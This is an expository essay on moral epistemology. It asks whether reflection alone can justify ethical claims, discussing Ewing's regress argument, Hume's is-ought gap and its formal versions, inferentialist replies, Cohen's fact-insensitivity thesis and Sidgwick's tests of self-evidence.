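# Whether Reflection Alone Can Justify Ethical Claims

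## The question and the ideas it rests on

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people could know, or at least have good reason to believe, that something is right or wrong. One of its central problems is where those reasons could come from. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Carl Knight says he thinks moral principles cannot be derived from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice except to appeal in some way to human judgment. Many philosophers agree, and think that careful reflection on what is right can justify moral beliefs. Others doubt that reflection can do more than organize the opinions a person began with.

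Elijah Chudnoff gives an everyday example in *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology*, a 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. You have promised to look after a friend's dog while the friend is away, but the dog is badly behaved and you are sick of it. Another friend then offers you a long, free holiday. You could take it only by neglecting the dog, which would be harmed, perhaps seriously. It seems clear that you ought to stay. What justifies you in believing this?

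Perhaps your feelings justify your belief, because the thought of the dog suffering repels you, or because you picture your friend coming home in tears and are ashamed. Perhaps you look at the dog asleep and simply see an animal that needs you. The philosophers Chudnoff calls a priorists think that at least part of the justification comes from reason, not from any of these experiences. This reasoning probably uses general principles about keeping promises and not causing harm.

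### Some terms

A descriptive claim is about how things are and gives no verdict on them, for example that you made a promise, that the dog cannot feed itself, or that most of your neighbours would disapprove if you left. The claim about the neighbours is descriptive because it reports their moral opinion without endorsing it. An ethical or moral claim gives a verdict, such as that you ought to stay, that leaving would be wrong, or that pain is bad.

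Asking what justifies a moral claim is different from asking whether it is true. A belief is justified if a person has good enough reason to hold it, and a justified belief can still be false. If your friend has cut the journey short and is an hour from home, you may no longer have a duty to stay, but you are justified in thinking that you do until you hear the news. Someone who settled the matter by tossing a coin might reach a true belief without any justification. Justification and truth are presumably still connected. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, note the common expectation that justified beliefs are, other things being equal, more likely to be true than unjustified ones, and much of the dispute depends on this expectation.

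Having good reasons for a belief is also different from holding it because of them. If you know about the promise but think you ought to stay only because your horoscope warns against travel, you have good reasons for your belief but don't base it on them. Philosophers say you have propositional justification but lack doxastic justification.

A belief is justified a priori if its justification does not rely on sensory experience beyond what a person needs to understand the claim. For example, you must have seen colours to understand the claim that nothing is both red all over and green all over, but once you understand it, you don't need to inspect any red objects. A belief is justified a posteriori if sensory experience supplies at least part of its support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* contrasts the claim that all bachelors are unmarried, which nobody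 needs to check by observation, with the claim that it is raining outside.

Whether a claim is analytic or synthetic is a separate matter, which depends on what makes it true. An analytic claim, such as the one about bachelors, is true by the meaning of its words alone. A synthetic claim is not true by meaning alone. The sun's distance from the earth, for example, is not part of any definition of "sun". The claim about red and green looks like a counterexample to the view that only analytic claims can have a priori justification, since not being green is not part of the definition of "red".

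That example matters in ethics because the principles people argue about look synthetic too. "Murder is wrong" may be true by definition, if "murder" means wrongful killing, but then it doesn't settle which killings are murders. "Promises ought to be kept" does not look like a definition. Matt Bedke, in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, makes the same observation about the basic duties listed by W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who in 1930 gave intuitionism its most influential form. Some philosophers think definitions connect moral words to descriptive ones. Anyone who disagrees with them but still thinks reflection alone can justify a principle about promises must hold that some synthetic claims can be justified a priori, which is a much stronger claim than that reflection can justify "bachelors are unmarried."

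The last two terms, foundationalism and coherentism, name different responses to a problem that arises when someone keeps asking "why?", as children do. Suppose you say you ought to stay because you promised. Asked why that matters, you say that people ought to keep their promises, and you can then be asked why that is so. The answers can go on forever, return to something already said, or stop. Foundationalists think they stop at beliefs that are justified without support from other beliefs and that support the rest. Coherentists think that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another.

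Coherentists usually avoid having to defend circular reasoning by holding that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, rather than passing in a line from one belief to the next. A single belief is then justified by being part of the system. Erik Olsson describes this reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis compared it to a trial in which the witnesses agree and the court reaches a verdict, though no single testimony would have been enough. But witnesses have normally seen something, and their agreement would be worth very little if none of them had been near the scene. Weak foundationalists address this problem by holding that starting beliefs have some credibility of their own, too little to justify them outright, and that coherence can raise it.

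### Ewing's regress argument

The British philosopher A. C. Ewing used the chain of questions to argue for intuition. In *Ethics* (1953) he observed that nobody had conclusively proved an ethical proposition from non-ethical ones, and that sense perception does not discover ethical facts. So if anyone knows any ethical truths, they must know some of them immediately. Chudnoff spells the reasoning out in six steps, which in slightly plainer words are these:

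1. If there are any justified beliefs at all, some of them are justified immediately, and these support the others.
2. Non-moral beliefs, however many, never justify a moral belief all by themselves.
3. So if there are any justified moral beliefs, some of those are justified immediately.
4. Only intuition can justify a moral belief immediately.
5. A belief that rests on intuition is justified a priori.
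6. So if there are any justified moral beliefs, some of them are justified a priori.

"Immediately" here means "without support from other beliefs", not "quickly". An intuition is a state in which a claim seems true when one thinks about it, without inference or sense perception. A good candidate is most people's sense that when tea is better than coffee and coffee is better than cocoa, tea must also be better than cocoa.

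Your belief that you ought to stay can illustrate how step 3 follows. If that belief is justified, its support leads back to beliefs that need no support. If all of those were descriptive, your moral belief would ultimately rest only on non-moral ones, which step 2 rules out. So at least one of them must be moral, perhaps the belief that people ought to keep their promises.

The conclusion is conditional, so a sceptic can accept every step and still hold that no moral beliefs are justified. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong comes close to this position. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, he finds no good grounds for thinking that people have a faculty that justifies any moral belief immediately. Ewing anticipated this kind of suspicion and replied that ethics is not alone in needing intuition. He wrote in a 1941 essay that to follow any argument, a person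 has to see that one step supports the next, and cannot get that from further argument. This is a fair reply to someone who distrusts intuition in general, but it does not show that intuitions about promises are as trustworthy as intuitions about logic.

Those who are not sceptics reject different steps of the argument. Coherentists reject the opening premise. Many defenders of reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgments agree after each has been revised in light of the other, are coherentists. Kauppinen and Hirvelä define the approach by two claims: no moral belief is fully justified unless it coheres with the person's other beliefs, and coherence of the right kind is enough. But they then argue that coherence is not enough unless the starting beliefs already have some credibility, so they recommend weak foundationalism. A weak foundationalist can agree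 with Ewing that some moral beliefs have support of their own, while denying that this support is ever enough by itself.

The premise that non-moral beliefs alone cannot justify a moral belief is appealing mostly because of Hume's Law, the thesis that no "ought" can be derived from an "is". Kieran Setiya and Declan Smithies, among others, reject the premise and argue that a moral belief can be justified by inference from non-moral beliefs alone. If they are right, the argument fails regardless of its claims about intuition.

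Some philosophers reject the claim that only intuition can immediately justify a moral belief, and appeal to perception or emotion instead. *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?* (Jones, 2025) argues that philosophers should take seriously the idea that moral justification rests entirely on other people's testimony. Other critics agree with Ewing that moral justification is a priori but disagree with him about its source. Robert Audi thinks that some moral claims are self-evident, meaning that an adequate understanding of them is enough to justify believing them, with or without any special experience. Immanuel Kant traced basic moral principles to the nature of practical reason, the kind of reason that governs action, and held that reason has insight into its own rules.

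Ewing never stated the premise that intuition provides a priori justification, and it is more open to dispute than it looks. Bedke describes a view on which moral intuitions are emotional, so that indignation, for instance, presents something to a person as unjust. A belief based on indignation is not obviously a product of pure thought. Chudnoff reserves the word "intuition" for states that are neither sensory nor emotional. This protects the premise, but the dispute then returns to whether intuition, so defined, is the only thing that could justify ethical claims.

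Constructivists are harder to classify because their central claim is about truth. They hold that moral truth is determined by what follows from, or survives, a procedure of practical reasoning. A constructivist can accept that some moral beliefs are justified a priori and explain this, as Ewing would not have, by saying that the reasoning helps make its own results true.

### What facts can do in moral thinking

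The complaint that reflection lacks input from the world is ambiguous, since there are at least four things that "input" could mean.

Facts could be the premises of a deduction. For example, you promised, nobody forced you, your friend has not released you, and the dog depends on you, so you ought to stay. Hume's Law forbids this use of facts because the conclusion is moral and none of the premises are.

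Far more often, people need facts to apply a principle they already hold. Nobody can conclude from "people ought to keep their promises" that you have a duty towards this particular dog without knowing that you made a promise about it. For the same reason, some moral disagreements turn out to be factual. Bedke gives the example of two people who disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because they disagree about whether lobsters feel pain. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that facts can be reasons for principles as well as for verdicts, but only for someone committed to a more basic principle that connects the two. For example, the fact that people make plans around promises is a reason to keep them if one already thinks it wrong to let down those who rely on us. *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* sets out the thesis that this chain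 of justification has to end in principles that do not depend on facts for their support.

Facts also bear on how far to trust a judgment. Suppose you carefully add up some figures for a tax return in your head, and then a calculator gives a different total. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show how experience can defeat a belief that was justified a priori, without relying on experience. You should give the belief up despite its original justification. Now suppose you discover that promises strike you as less binding whenever breaking one would get you something you want. Nothing follows from that discovery about whether you ought to stay, but it does give you a reason to discount the thought you had with the ticket in your hand, that the dog will probably manage. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, argue that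 theories about when intuitions are trustworthy should enter the process as background theories and help to decide which judgments a person drops. Discounting your thought about the dog still depends partly on a moral assumption, that wanting a holiday makes no difference to what you owe your friend.

There is also the fact that people make the moral judgments they do. Ross called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics". John Rawls, the American political philosopher who coined the term "reflective equilibrium", described considered judgments (roughly, those made calmly, with confidence and without a personal stake) as a "limited class of facts" for checking principles against. This makes ethics sound like a science with its own observations, but it conflates the psychological fact that you judge you ought to stay with the moral claim that you ought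 to stay. Getting from one to the other requires the further assumption that such judgments have some initial credibility, and critics including Richard Brandt objected that believing a thing firmly is no sign that it has any.

An approach to ethics can give up deducing moral claims from facts and still use facts in other ways. A follower of Ross may hold that no description of the world entails a duty to keep promises, and still use facts to find out what someone promised, to discard judgments made in anger, and to learn what thoughtful people believe. Reflection "alone" is therefore compatible with knowing a great deal about the world. The claim is only that this knowledge does not justify the most basic moral beliefs.

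### Arbitrariness and unreliability

Critics doubt that this is enough, and their doubts come down to two charges that are easy to confuse.

The charge of arbitrariness is that other starting points would have served as well. Someone who starts out convinced that a promise binds only while keeping it suits the promiser can fit principles to cases, explain away the cases that don't fit, and conclude that you should break your promise and take the holiday. Epistemologists call the general problem the alternative systems objection. For any coherent system of beliefs, there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. Sinnott-Armstrong presses this objection against coherentism in ethics, but it is not obvious that intuitionism avoids it, since two people can have contrary intuitions.

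The existence of a rival system is, by itself, a weak objection. Beisbart and Brun point out that justification is relative to a person's position, so one person can be justified in believing what another is not, just as two detectives with different evidence can reasonably suspect different people. The objection becomes serious when the critic adds that nothing favours one set of starting points over the other except that somebody happens to have it. Even Catherine Elgin, who defends a version of reflective equilibrium, concedes that what people actually accept is "fraught with idiosyncrasy" (quoted in Knight, *Reflective Equilibrium*).

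The charge of unreliability is that even if everyone who reflected carefully ended up with the same moral beliefs, there might be nothing to tie those beliefs to what is right. When raised against coherentism, this is called the isolation objection. If coherence is purely a matter of how beliefs relate to each other, it is hard to see why coherence should be a guide to anything outside them. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that false beliefs can support and explain one another in all the ways that true ones can, so learning that a set of beliefs is coherent does not by itself make the beliefs more likely to be true.

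The charge that reflection is unreliable and the charge that it leads to rival answers could each hold without the other. If all human beings had the same bias, towards their own kin for example, reflection might bring them all to the same wrong answer. Rival answers also don't prove unreliability, just as a thermometer that works is still reliable when it disagrees with a broken one.

Answering one charge can also make the other more serious. A constructivist who holds that moral truth just is whatever survives reflection has closed the gap between reflection and truth. But if people who start with different moral views end with different ones, then torture could be wrong for one person and not for another, depending on the views each happened to start with.

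## Whether moral conclusions can be drawn from descriptive facts

Ewing's regress argument needs the premise that non-moral beliefs alone never justify a moral belief. Chudnoff notes that Ewing and earlier intuitionists assumed the Scottish philosopher David Hume had established this in a single paragraph of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). The paragraph follows a longer argument that morality does not come from reason. Hume remarks that every writer on morality he has read begins in the ordinary way, by proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, and then suddenly switches from statements with "is" to statements with "ought". Readers hardly notice the change, but Hume thinks it is important. He argues that "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer must explain how it could follow from others that are entirely different.

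Scholars disagree about how much Hume meant by this. Qu writes in *Laying Down Hume's Law* that most think either that Hume ruled out logical inferences from "is" to "ought" or that he only raised a difficulty that could be overcome. Qu argues that Hume ruled out inferences of every kind. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, Pigden (1989) suggests that Hume probably had in mind the syllogism, the main form of argument in the logic books of his day. The conclusion of a valid syllogism contains only terms that appear in its premises, so it cannot contain "ought" unless a premise does.

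Pigden also points out that Ralph Cudworth, a rationalist about ethics, stated much the same principle as Hume's Law before Hume did, and that Thomas Reid, who believed in moral truths, readily accepted the law. A person can therefore accept Hume's Law without thinking that morality is a matter of feeling.

### Four kinds of autonomy

The slogan that you can't get an "ought" from an "is" could mean several things. Chudnoff separates four theses:

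- Logical autonomy: no moral claim follows from non-moral claims by logic alone.
- Conceptual autonomy: no moral claim follows from non-moral claims by virtue of the concepts involved.
- Metaphysical autonomy: no moral fact reduces to non-moral facts.
- Epistemic autonomy: no moral belief is justified wholly on the basis of non-moral beliefs.

Ewing's argument needs epistemic autonomy. The distinctions wouldn't matter much if the four theses stood or fell together, but they don't.

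If you know that a friend is leaving in a fortnight, you can justifiably conclude that she is leaving in more than a week. This doesn't follow by logic alone, because the meaning of "fortnight" is not part of logic. Ethics could be like this. If it were part of the concept of a promise that people ought to keep their promises, logical autonomy would still hold, but conceptual autonomy would fail. Epistemic autonomy would probably fail too, since knowing that you promised might then be enough to conclude that you ought to stay with the dog.

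Metaphysical autonomy and epistemic autonomy can also each hold without the other. Smithies, in *Moral Knowledge by Deduction* (2022), borrows an example from Sarah McGrath. Water necessarily contains oxygen, but an ancient scientist who knew that a glass contained water had no reason to believe that it contained oxygen. Similarly, goodness might turn out to be some natural property, such as whatever makes people happy, even if knowing what makes people happy never justified anyone in calling it good. Conversely, your neighbour's car in the driveway can justify you in believing that she is home, although her being home is a different fact from her car being there. Moral facts might likewise be something over and above the non-moral facts that are evidence for them.

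### Prior's dilemma

Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, defended logical autonomy in a book in 1949 and attacked it in an article in 1960. Chudnoff restates the attack using the dog:

- (A) I promised to care for the dog.
- (B) I ought to care for the dog.
- (C) Either I promised to care for the dog, or I ought to care for the dog.

A ("I promised") does not logically entail B. But A does entail C ("either I promised or B"), because an "either ... or" claim is true whenever one of its halves is true. C and "I did not promise" together entail B, because if the first half of C is false, the second half has to be true. Prior asks whether C is a moral claim.

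1. Suppose C is moral. Then the inference from A to C has a non-moral premise and a moral conclusion.
2. Suppose C is not moral. Then the inference from C and "I did not promise" to B has two non-moral premises and a moral conclusion.
3. C either is moral or is not, so logical autonomy is false.

Logical autonomy is a claim about every valid argument, so this counterexample refutes it, even though it looks like a trick and wouldn't help anyone decide what to do about the dog. The two inferences can't even be chained together, since one needs the premise that you promised and the other needs the premise that you didn't. Defenders of logical autonomy still had to state their claim more precisely.

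Pigden's repair starts from the old idea that you can't get out of a valid argument what you haven't put in. He says that an expression occurs vacuously in a conclusion if replacing it there with any other expression of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. For example, replacing "ought to care for the dog" with "am a hedgehog" in the inference from A to C gives "I promised to care for the dog, so either I promised to care for the dog or I am a hedgehog", which is just as valid. Pigden then proves that an expression missing from the premises can only occur vacuously in the conclusion.

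If an argument is valid and its premises do not contain "ought", replacing "ought" in the conclusion with some other word cannot make the argument invalid. Suppose it did. Then there would be a possible case in which the premises are true and the altered conclusion is false. In that case, let "ought" mean whatever the replacement word means. The premises are still true, since they do not contain "ought", but the original conclusion is now false. This contradicts the assumption that the original argument was valid, because a logically valid argument has to work whatever its non-logical words mean.

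This covers both of Prior's inferences. "Ought" is vacuous in the inference from A to C. It isn't vacuous in the inference to B, but it already appears in the premise C.

The proof does assume that "ought" is not a logical word, like "or". In deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, it is one. An early system by Georg Henrik von Wright has an axiom that, for any act, either doing it or not doing it is permissible. If that is a truth of logic, it follows from any premises, including descriptive ones. Pigden replies that the axiom is a moral claim and belongs among the premises, because it rules out tragic situations, allowed by some moral outlooks, in which a person does wrong whatever they do. This seems a good reply, since people who disagree about whether such situations exist are having a moral disagreement.

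### Formal versions of Hume's Law

Greg Restall and Gillian Russell took a different approach in "Barriers to Implication" (2010), by denying that every claim has to be either moral or descriptive. In outline, they classify claims by what happens when the moral standards change but the facts stay the same. A true descriptive claim stays true under every such change, while a true moral claim would become false under at least one. C is neither kind. If you promised, it is true whatever the standards are. If you didn't promise, and it is true only because you ought to care for the dog anyway, a change of standards could make it false. So neither of Prior's inferences leads from descriptive claims to a moral one.

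No consistent set of descriptive claims entails a moral claim. If one did, the moral claim would be true in every case where all the descriptive claims were true. But in any such case, some change of standards would make the moral claim false and leave the descriptive claims true, so they do not entail it.

A drawback of this approach is that it also puts "if I promised, I ought to care for the dog" in the middle category, although many people would call it a moral claim. Logicians usually count an "if" claim as true when its first half is false, so if I made no promise, this one is true whatever the standards are. Russell returned to the problem in *How to prove Hume's Law* (2021), which derives a precise version of the law from a more general theorem about what cannot follow from what. The same theorem yields several less controversial barriers, including the familiar one between particular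 and universal claims. However many white swans you list, you could add a black one to the world without making anything on your list false, so the list never entails that all swans are white.

In 1988, Toomas Karmo defended the more modest thesis that an argument from "is" to "ought" may be valid but is never sound. A sound argument is a valid one with true premises. For Karmo, a sentence is ethical if, given the actual facts, it is true on some moral standards and false on others. If you did promise, C is true on any standard, so it isn't ethical. If you didn't, C is ethical, but the premise that you promised is false.

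Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, offers a counterexample to the claim that ethical conclusions can't follow from non-ethical premises. The first premise is that some ethical claims are true. The second is that either no ethical claim is true, or torturing babies just for fun is wrong. It follows that torturing babies just for fun is wrong. Maitzen argues that neither premise is ethical. The second, for instance, would be true in a world where no ethical claim was true, so it can't be an ethical claim in that world.

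Even if Maitzen is right about the logic, it is hard to see how anyone could learn from this argument that torture is wrong. Someone who accepts that some ethical claims are true has hardly any reason to accept the "either ... or" premise, except that torturing babies is wrong. Logical autonomy could fail in this way without affecting epistemic autonomy.

### Why the gap is not special to ethics

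Pigden's proof applies to hedgehogs as much as to obligations. Premises that don't mention hedgehogs entail only vacuous conclusions about them. Nobody concludes from this that zoologists need a special faculty for detecting hedgehogs, or that beliefs about hedgehogs have no support. If you hear snuffling in the garden at night and find a spiny ball under the hedge, you can reasonably believe that it's a hedgehog, even if a description of the noise and the spines doesn't entail it.

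Pigden thinks that ethics came to look special because of verificationism, a theory of meaning popular in the mid-twentieth century. Verificationists typically held that the meaning of an ordinary factual statement ties it to the observations that would confirm it. On that view, a statement about hedgehogs follows from statements about what people see and hear, and ethics seems to be the only subject with a gap between evidence and conclusion. R. M. Hare took the gap to mean that moral judgments differ in kind from descriptive ones. Philippa Foot also accepted a loose verificationism, but argued that moral judgments are tied to evidence in the same way as judgments about inflation or tumours, so there is no gap. If verificationism is false, as most philosophers now think, there are gaps in every subject, and the one in ethics needs no special explanation.

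The comparison with hedgehogs is limited, though, because people can learn which noises and droppings are signs of a hedgehog by looking at hedgehogs. It is less clear how anyone learns which facts are signs that something ought to be done.

### Inferring an "ought" from plain facts

Some philosophers think people draw moral conclusions from descriptive facts all the time and are often justified in doing so. In *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument*, Jacob Sparks (2019) gives the example of seeing that an old man has collapsed and is in pain, which seems to support the conclusions that something bad has happened and that you ought to help. Sparks calls the view that non-moral beliefs can justify moral ones "moral inferentialism", and thinks its opponents confuse justification with entailment. Very few everyday conclusions follow from their premises with certainty, so the lack of an entailment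 from "he has collapsed" to "I ought to help" does not show that the inference is bad.

The usual reply is that you are silently relying on a moral principle, such as that people ought to help those in pain. Sparks has two answers. The first is that the principles people could be relying on are mostly false. You may think a woman did wrong because she dropped a bowling ball out of a window, but you don't think everyone who drops a bowling ball out of a window does wrong. You could add "other things being equal", but then it's unclear how you know the hedged principle or what it adds to the inference.

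The other answer comes from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the original premises are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs yet another premise, and so on without end. At some point, a person has to go from premises to a conclusion without first adding a belief that connects them, so not every inference needs a linking belief. This leaves open whether moral inferences need one, and Sparks uses cases such as the bowling ball to argue that they don't.

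Kieran Setiya defended a related position in 2012, that evidence in ethics reduces to evidence about other things, but does not think this evidence entails the moral conclusion. Smithies goes further and argues that it often does, so people can gain moral knowledge by deduction from non-moral premises. In an example from Gilbert Harman, you see some teenagers torturing a cat for fun. Smithies thinks you can deduce that they are doing wrong without first knowing that torturing cats for fun is always wrong. Your moral belief depends on your beliefs about the facts, which gives this view some support. If someone you trusted told you the teenagers were acting in a play, you would no longer have any reason to think they were doing wrong. But that would also be true if you were applying a principle to the facts, so it is weak evidence that the facts are enough by themselves.

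Promises are harder for Smithies, because breaking one is sometimes right. It doesn't follow from "my friend broke a promise" that he did wrong, since he might have been rescuing a drowning toddler. Adding "and he had no good enough reason" would make the premise moral, while ruling out every possible excuse in non-moral terms would make it endless. Smithies replies that people know endlessly many things without listing them. You know there are no elephants, waterfalls or tightrope walkers in your room, though you probably hadn't thought about any of them until now. You can know in the same way that your friend wasn't rescuing a toddler or doing any of the other things that would excuse him.

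Smithies calls this kind of entailment evidential. P evidentially entails Q if any possible evidence would make it certain that if P is true, Q is true. It follows that no evidence *e* can support P more strongly than Q, or in symbols, Pr(Q | *e*) ≥ Pr(P | *e*). "This is red" evidentially entails "this is coloured", but "this is water" does not evidentially entail "this contains oxygen", as the ancient scientist's position shows. Smithies concedes that the entailment of moral claims isn't logical. He doesn't think it comes from the meanings of moral words either, because a nihilist who denies that anything is wrong can still understand those words. G. E. Moore's open question argument points the same way. Smithies offers no general test for which moral claims are evidentially entailed, and compares the demand for one to a sceptic's demand for a proof that induction works.

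If Smithies is right, Ewing's premise is false, but reflection can still justify moral principles. You can suppose that someone is torturing a cat for fun without having seen any teenagers do it. You can then deduce from this that they are doing wrong, and conclude that if anyone tortures a cat for fun, they are doing wrong. This conclusion doesn't rest on observation, so it is justified a priori. You can therefore reject epistemic autonomy without holding that moral principles are justified by experience.

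### Responding to the right facts

Chudnoff raises a problem for all these accounts. Suppose you infer that you ought to care for the dog from the fact that you promised to, but only because you tend to conclude that you ought to care for any dog that anyone mentions. Your premise is a good reason for your conclusion, but your belief isn't justified, because you're responding merely to the dog and not to the promise, which is what makes the premise a good reason. If only moral information about which facts matter could make you respond to the promise, then the inference needs moral input. You couldn't infer that information from non-moral facts, because the same problem would come up again.

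One possible answer, from Smithies, is that sensitivity to the right facts could be a skill rather than a belief. People can reason well without a theory of which arguments are valid, as long as they are disposed to draw conclusions that they would not easily draw unless the premises entailed them. Similarly, someone who responds to promises in the right way might have a moral skill without any prior moral knowledge. This view is coherent and would rescue the inference, but it gives little help to a person who wonders whether they have the skill. Someone who regularly infers "so I may leave" from "leaving would be more fun" also has a disposition, and may be just as confident in it.

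Two people might know all the relevant facts about Saddam Hussein's crimes and still disagree about whether it was permissible to execute him. Smithies thinks both are in a position to deduce the answer, but that human beings aren't good enough at moral deduction to do it. In such cases, Smithies says, people need to reflect on why the facts matter or defer to someone with more moral expertise. Sparks similarly thinks that finding out which inferences are good is a central task of moral philosophy, and that nobody can complete it in advance. So even philosophers who think that facts alone can justify moral beliefs rely on reflection when it isn't obvious what the facts support.

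In *Against inferential moral knowledge* (2025), Marvin Backes defends Hume's Law against these accounts. Backes raises doubts about the leading versions, constructs a new one that promises to avoid their shortcomings, and argues that it fails too. Including this improved version makes the case stronger than criticizing only the published ones would. The argument still supports only pessimism, as Backes says, and doesn't prove that no inferential account could succeed.

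Even if Hume's Law rules out inferring an "ought" from an "is", descriptive evidence might justify moral beliefs in some other way. *Making Moral Judgments on Adequate Grounds* (2025) discusses a man who causes a server distress. It argues that, under certain conditions, evidence that he caused the distress is enough to justify the belief that he acted wrongly, without any inference. If so, the spirit of epistemic autonomy would be hard to defend, whether or not Hume's Law holds. This view would still need an explanation of why distress is evidence of wrongdoing and the colour of the man's coat is not.

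### Cohen on facts and principles

G. A. Cohen defended the thesis that a person's most basic principles rest on no facts in *Facts and principles* (2003). He was arguing against what he took to be the dominant view in political philosophy, that facts, for instance about human psychology, help to justify even those principles. Cohen's argument has three premises, which in plain words are these:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
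2. The explanation involves a more basic principle, which a person could go on accepting even if they stopped believing the fact.
3. These explanations do not go on forever.

One fact that supports the rule against driving after drinking is that alcohol slows people's reactions. This presumably matters because people shouldn't put others in danger for the sake of convenience, and you could still believe that if alcohol turned out to have no effect on drivers. That principle may also depend on a fact, that people can be injured, but this fact matters because it is wrong to injure people without good reason. You could still accept this last principle if everyone became invulnerable, though you would have no occasion to apply it.

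Daniel Kofman, in *How Insensitive*, objects that it is too easy to produce principles that don't depend on facts, because you can turn any fact into a condition, as in "if alcohol slows people's reactions, nobody should drive after drinking". Even someone who thinks alcohol is harmless can accept this, but it does not explain why slow reactions matter. Kofman thinks a real explanation either brings the rule under a more general principle or shows what is valuable in light of the facts. If it only shows what is valuable, it does not seem to involve a more basic principle.

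Cohen's defenders can reply that the principle about danger is more than a trivial restatement, because it also explains why people shouldn't drive when they are exhausted or fire guns into the air. This reply works well for rules about driving, but less well for the collapsed man, whose pain seems to be a reason to help him without any background principle. A defender could say that anyone who treats his pain as a reason is committed to some principle about pain, whether or not this man is really in pain. That is plausible, but being committed to a principle is different from relying on it. On Smithies' account, people can know that a particular act is wrong before they work out the principle. Smithies and Cohen could therefore agree that some principles don't depend on facts, but disagree about whether judgments about particular cases need support from such principles.

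Cohen also applies the thesis to everyone's principles, whether or not they are correct. According to Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009), his only condition is that the person clearly understands what their principles are and why they hold them. Someone who thinks that only their own family matters can meet this condition, and will then also have basic principles that rest on no facts. Cohen's argument therefore can't show that anyone else's principles are better justified than theirs.

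## The view that some moral truths are self-evident

Intuitionists think some moral principles are self-evident, so anyone who understands them well enough is justified in believing them without an argument. If this is right, people can be justified in holding a basic principle even when they can't appeal to facts or deeper principles to support it. Without such justification, a person who thinks only their own family matters and a person who thinks everyone matters equally may both seem to be taking their principles for granted.

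### Premises without proofs

People in every subject have to stop arguing somewhere, so calling a moral principle self-evident need not be a refusal to argue. Proofs in geometry rest on axioms that mathematicians accept without proof, such as that if you add equals to equals, the wholes are equal, and people don't conclude from this that geometry is a matter of taste. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, argued that people rely on the same trust in reason when they accept basic moral principles, and that they have no justification for trusting it in mathematics but not in ethics.

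Intuitionists are right that the lack of a proof doesn't discredit ethical principles in particular, since it would discredit arithmetic too. This argument, like Ewing's similar reply about logic, doesn't show that moral intuitions are as reliable as mathematical ones. That depends partly on where the intuitions come from.

A self-evident truth is one you can know just from understanding the words, and it need not be obvious. Bedke's example is that one man can be both the father and the grandfather of the same child, which takes a moment to work out. It is obvious that a brick will fall if you let go of it, but this isn't self-evident, because you know it from experience.

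Calling a principle self-evident doesn't rule out arguing for it. In *The establishment of ethical first principles* (1879), the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered why people rarely accept a first principle without some defence of it, if first principles need no proof. He answered that a claim can be knowable by itself even though a particular person needs some reasoning to connect it with what they already believe. For example, you might ask someone who cares only about their own family whether strangers would be right to ignore that family's suffering. The question doesn't prove that everyone matters, but it may help the person see it.

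### Sidgwick's four tests

Sidgwick thought that much of what feels self-evident is not. Strong feelings can pass for insights, and so can opinions that people have heard all their lives. Most people can see at a glance what is polite, just as they can see what is right, yet etiquette is only custom. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, therefore set four conditions for treating an apparently self-evident claim as certain, or as nearly certain as anyone can make it:

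1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection, which should expose mere impulses and familiar opinions.
3. It is consistent with the other claims that the person accepts as self-evident.
4. Nobody whose judgment is equally trustworthy denies it.

The reason for the last condition is that truth is the same for everyone, so if two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Sidgwick thought that if you have no more reason to suspect an error in the other person's mind than in your own, comparing the two judgments should leave you neutral, at least for the moment.

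Most everyday moral rules fail the test of self-evidence. Nearly everyone accepts them while they are vague, but the agreement disappears when someone tries to make them exact. According to *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions*, the rules are then unclear, or clear but disputed, or in conflict with each other. Sidgwick wrote that even "I ought to keep my promises", however true it might be, was not self-evident to him and seemed to need further justification.

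A few abstract principles did better. One was that it is wrong to put a smaller good for oneself ahead of a larger good for someone else. Sidgwick found this as self-evident as the axiom that equals added to equals are equal. The principle is worth checking against his own conditions for self-evidence.

Sidgwick's principle is fairly clear, but partly because it leaves open what is good for anyone and how to compare one person's good with another's. Lane (2018), in *A Critique of A Priori Moral Knowledge*, raises a similar objection to theories like Sidgwick's in general, arguing that some of the basic claims in each theory either can't be known a priori or aren't definite enough to justify the moral claims that are supposed to rest on them.

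The principle holds up well on reflection. It can hardly come from selfishness, and it probably doesn't come from custom, which generally lets people put themselves and their families first. Still, anyone brought up on the Golden Rule has heard something similar many times, so familiarity may explain some of the principle's appeal.

Consistency is harder to establish. Sidgwick also thought it self-evident that a person should not prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one. That doesn't conflict with the principle about other people, because it only forbids favouring the present. But he also thought it reasonable to seek one's own greatest good, which can make someone else lose more than one gains, and he never found a satisfactory way to reconcile this with the principle about other people.

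The principle does worst on Sidgwick's test of agreement, because egoists reject it. He could remain certain of it only if he had some reason, besides the disagreement itself, to think that egoists were more likely to be mistaken than he was. By his own standard, the principle is less secure than the axiom about equals.

### Moore's open question

Self-evidence would be easy to explain if moral words had descriptive definitions. If "good" meant "pleasant", "pleasure is good" would be as trivial as "bachelors are unmarried". G. E. Moore argued against all such definitions in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903).

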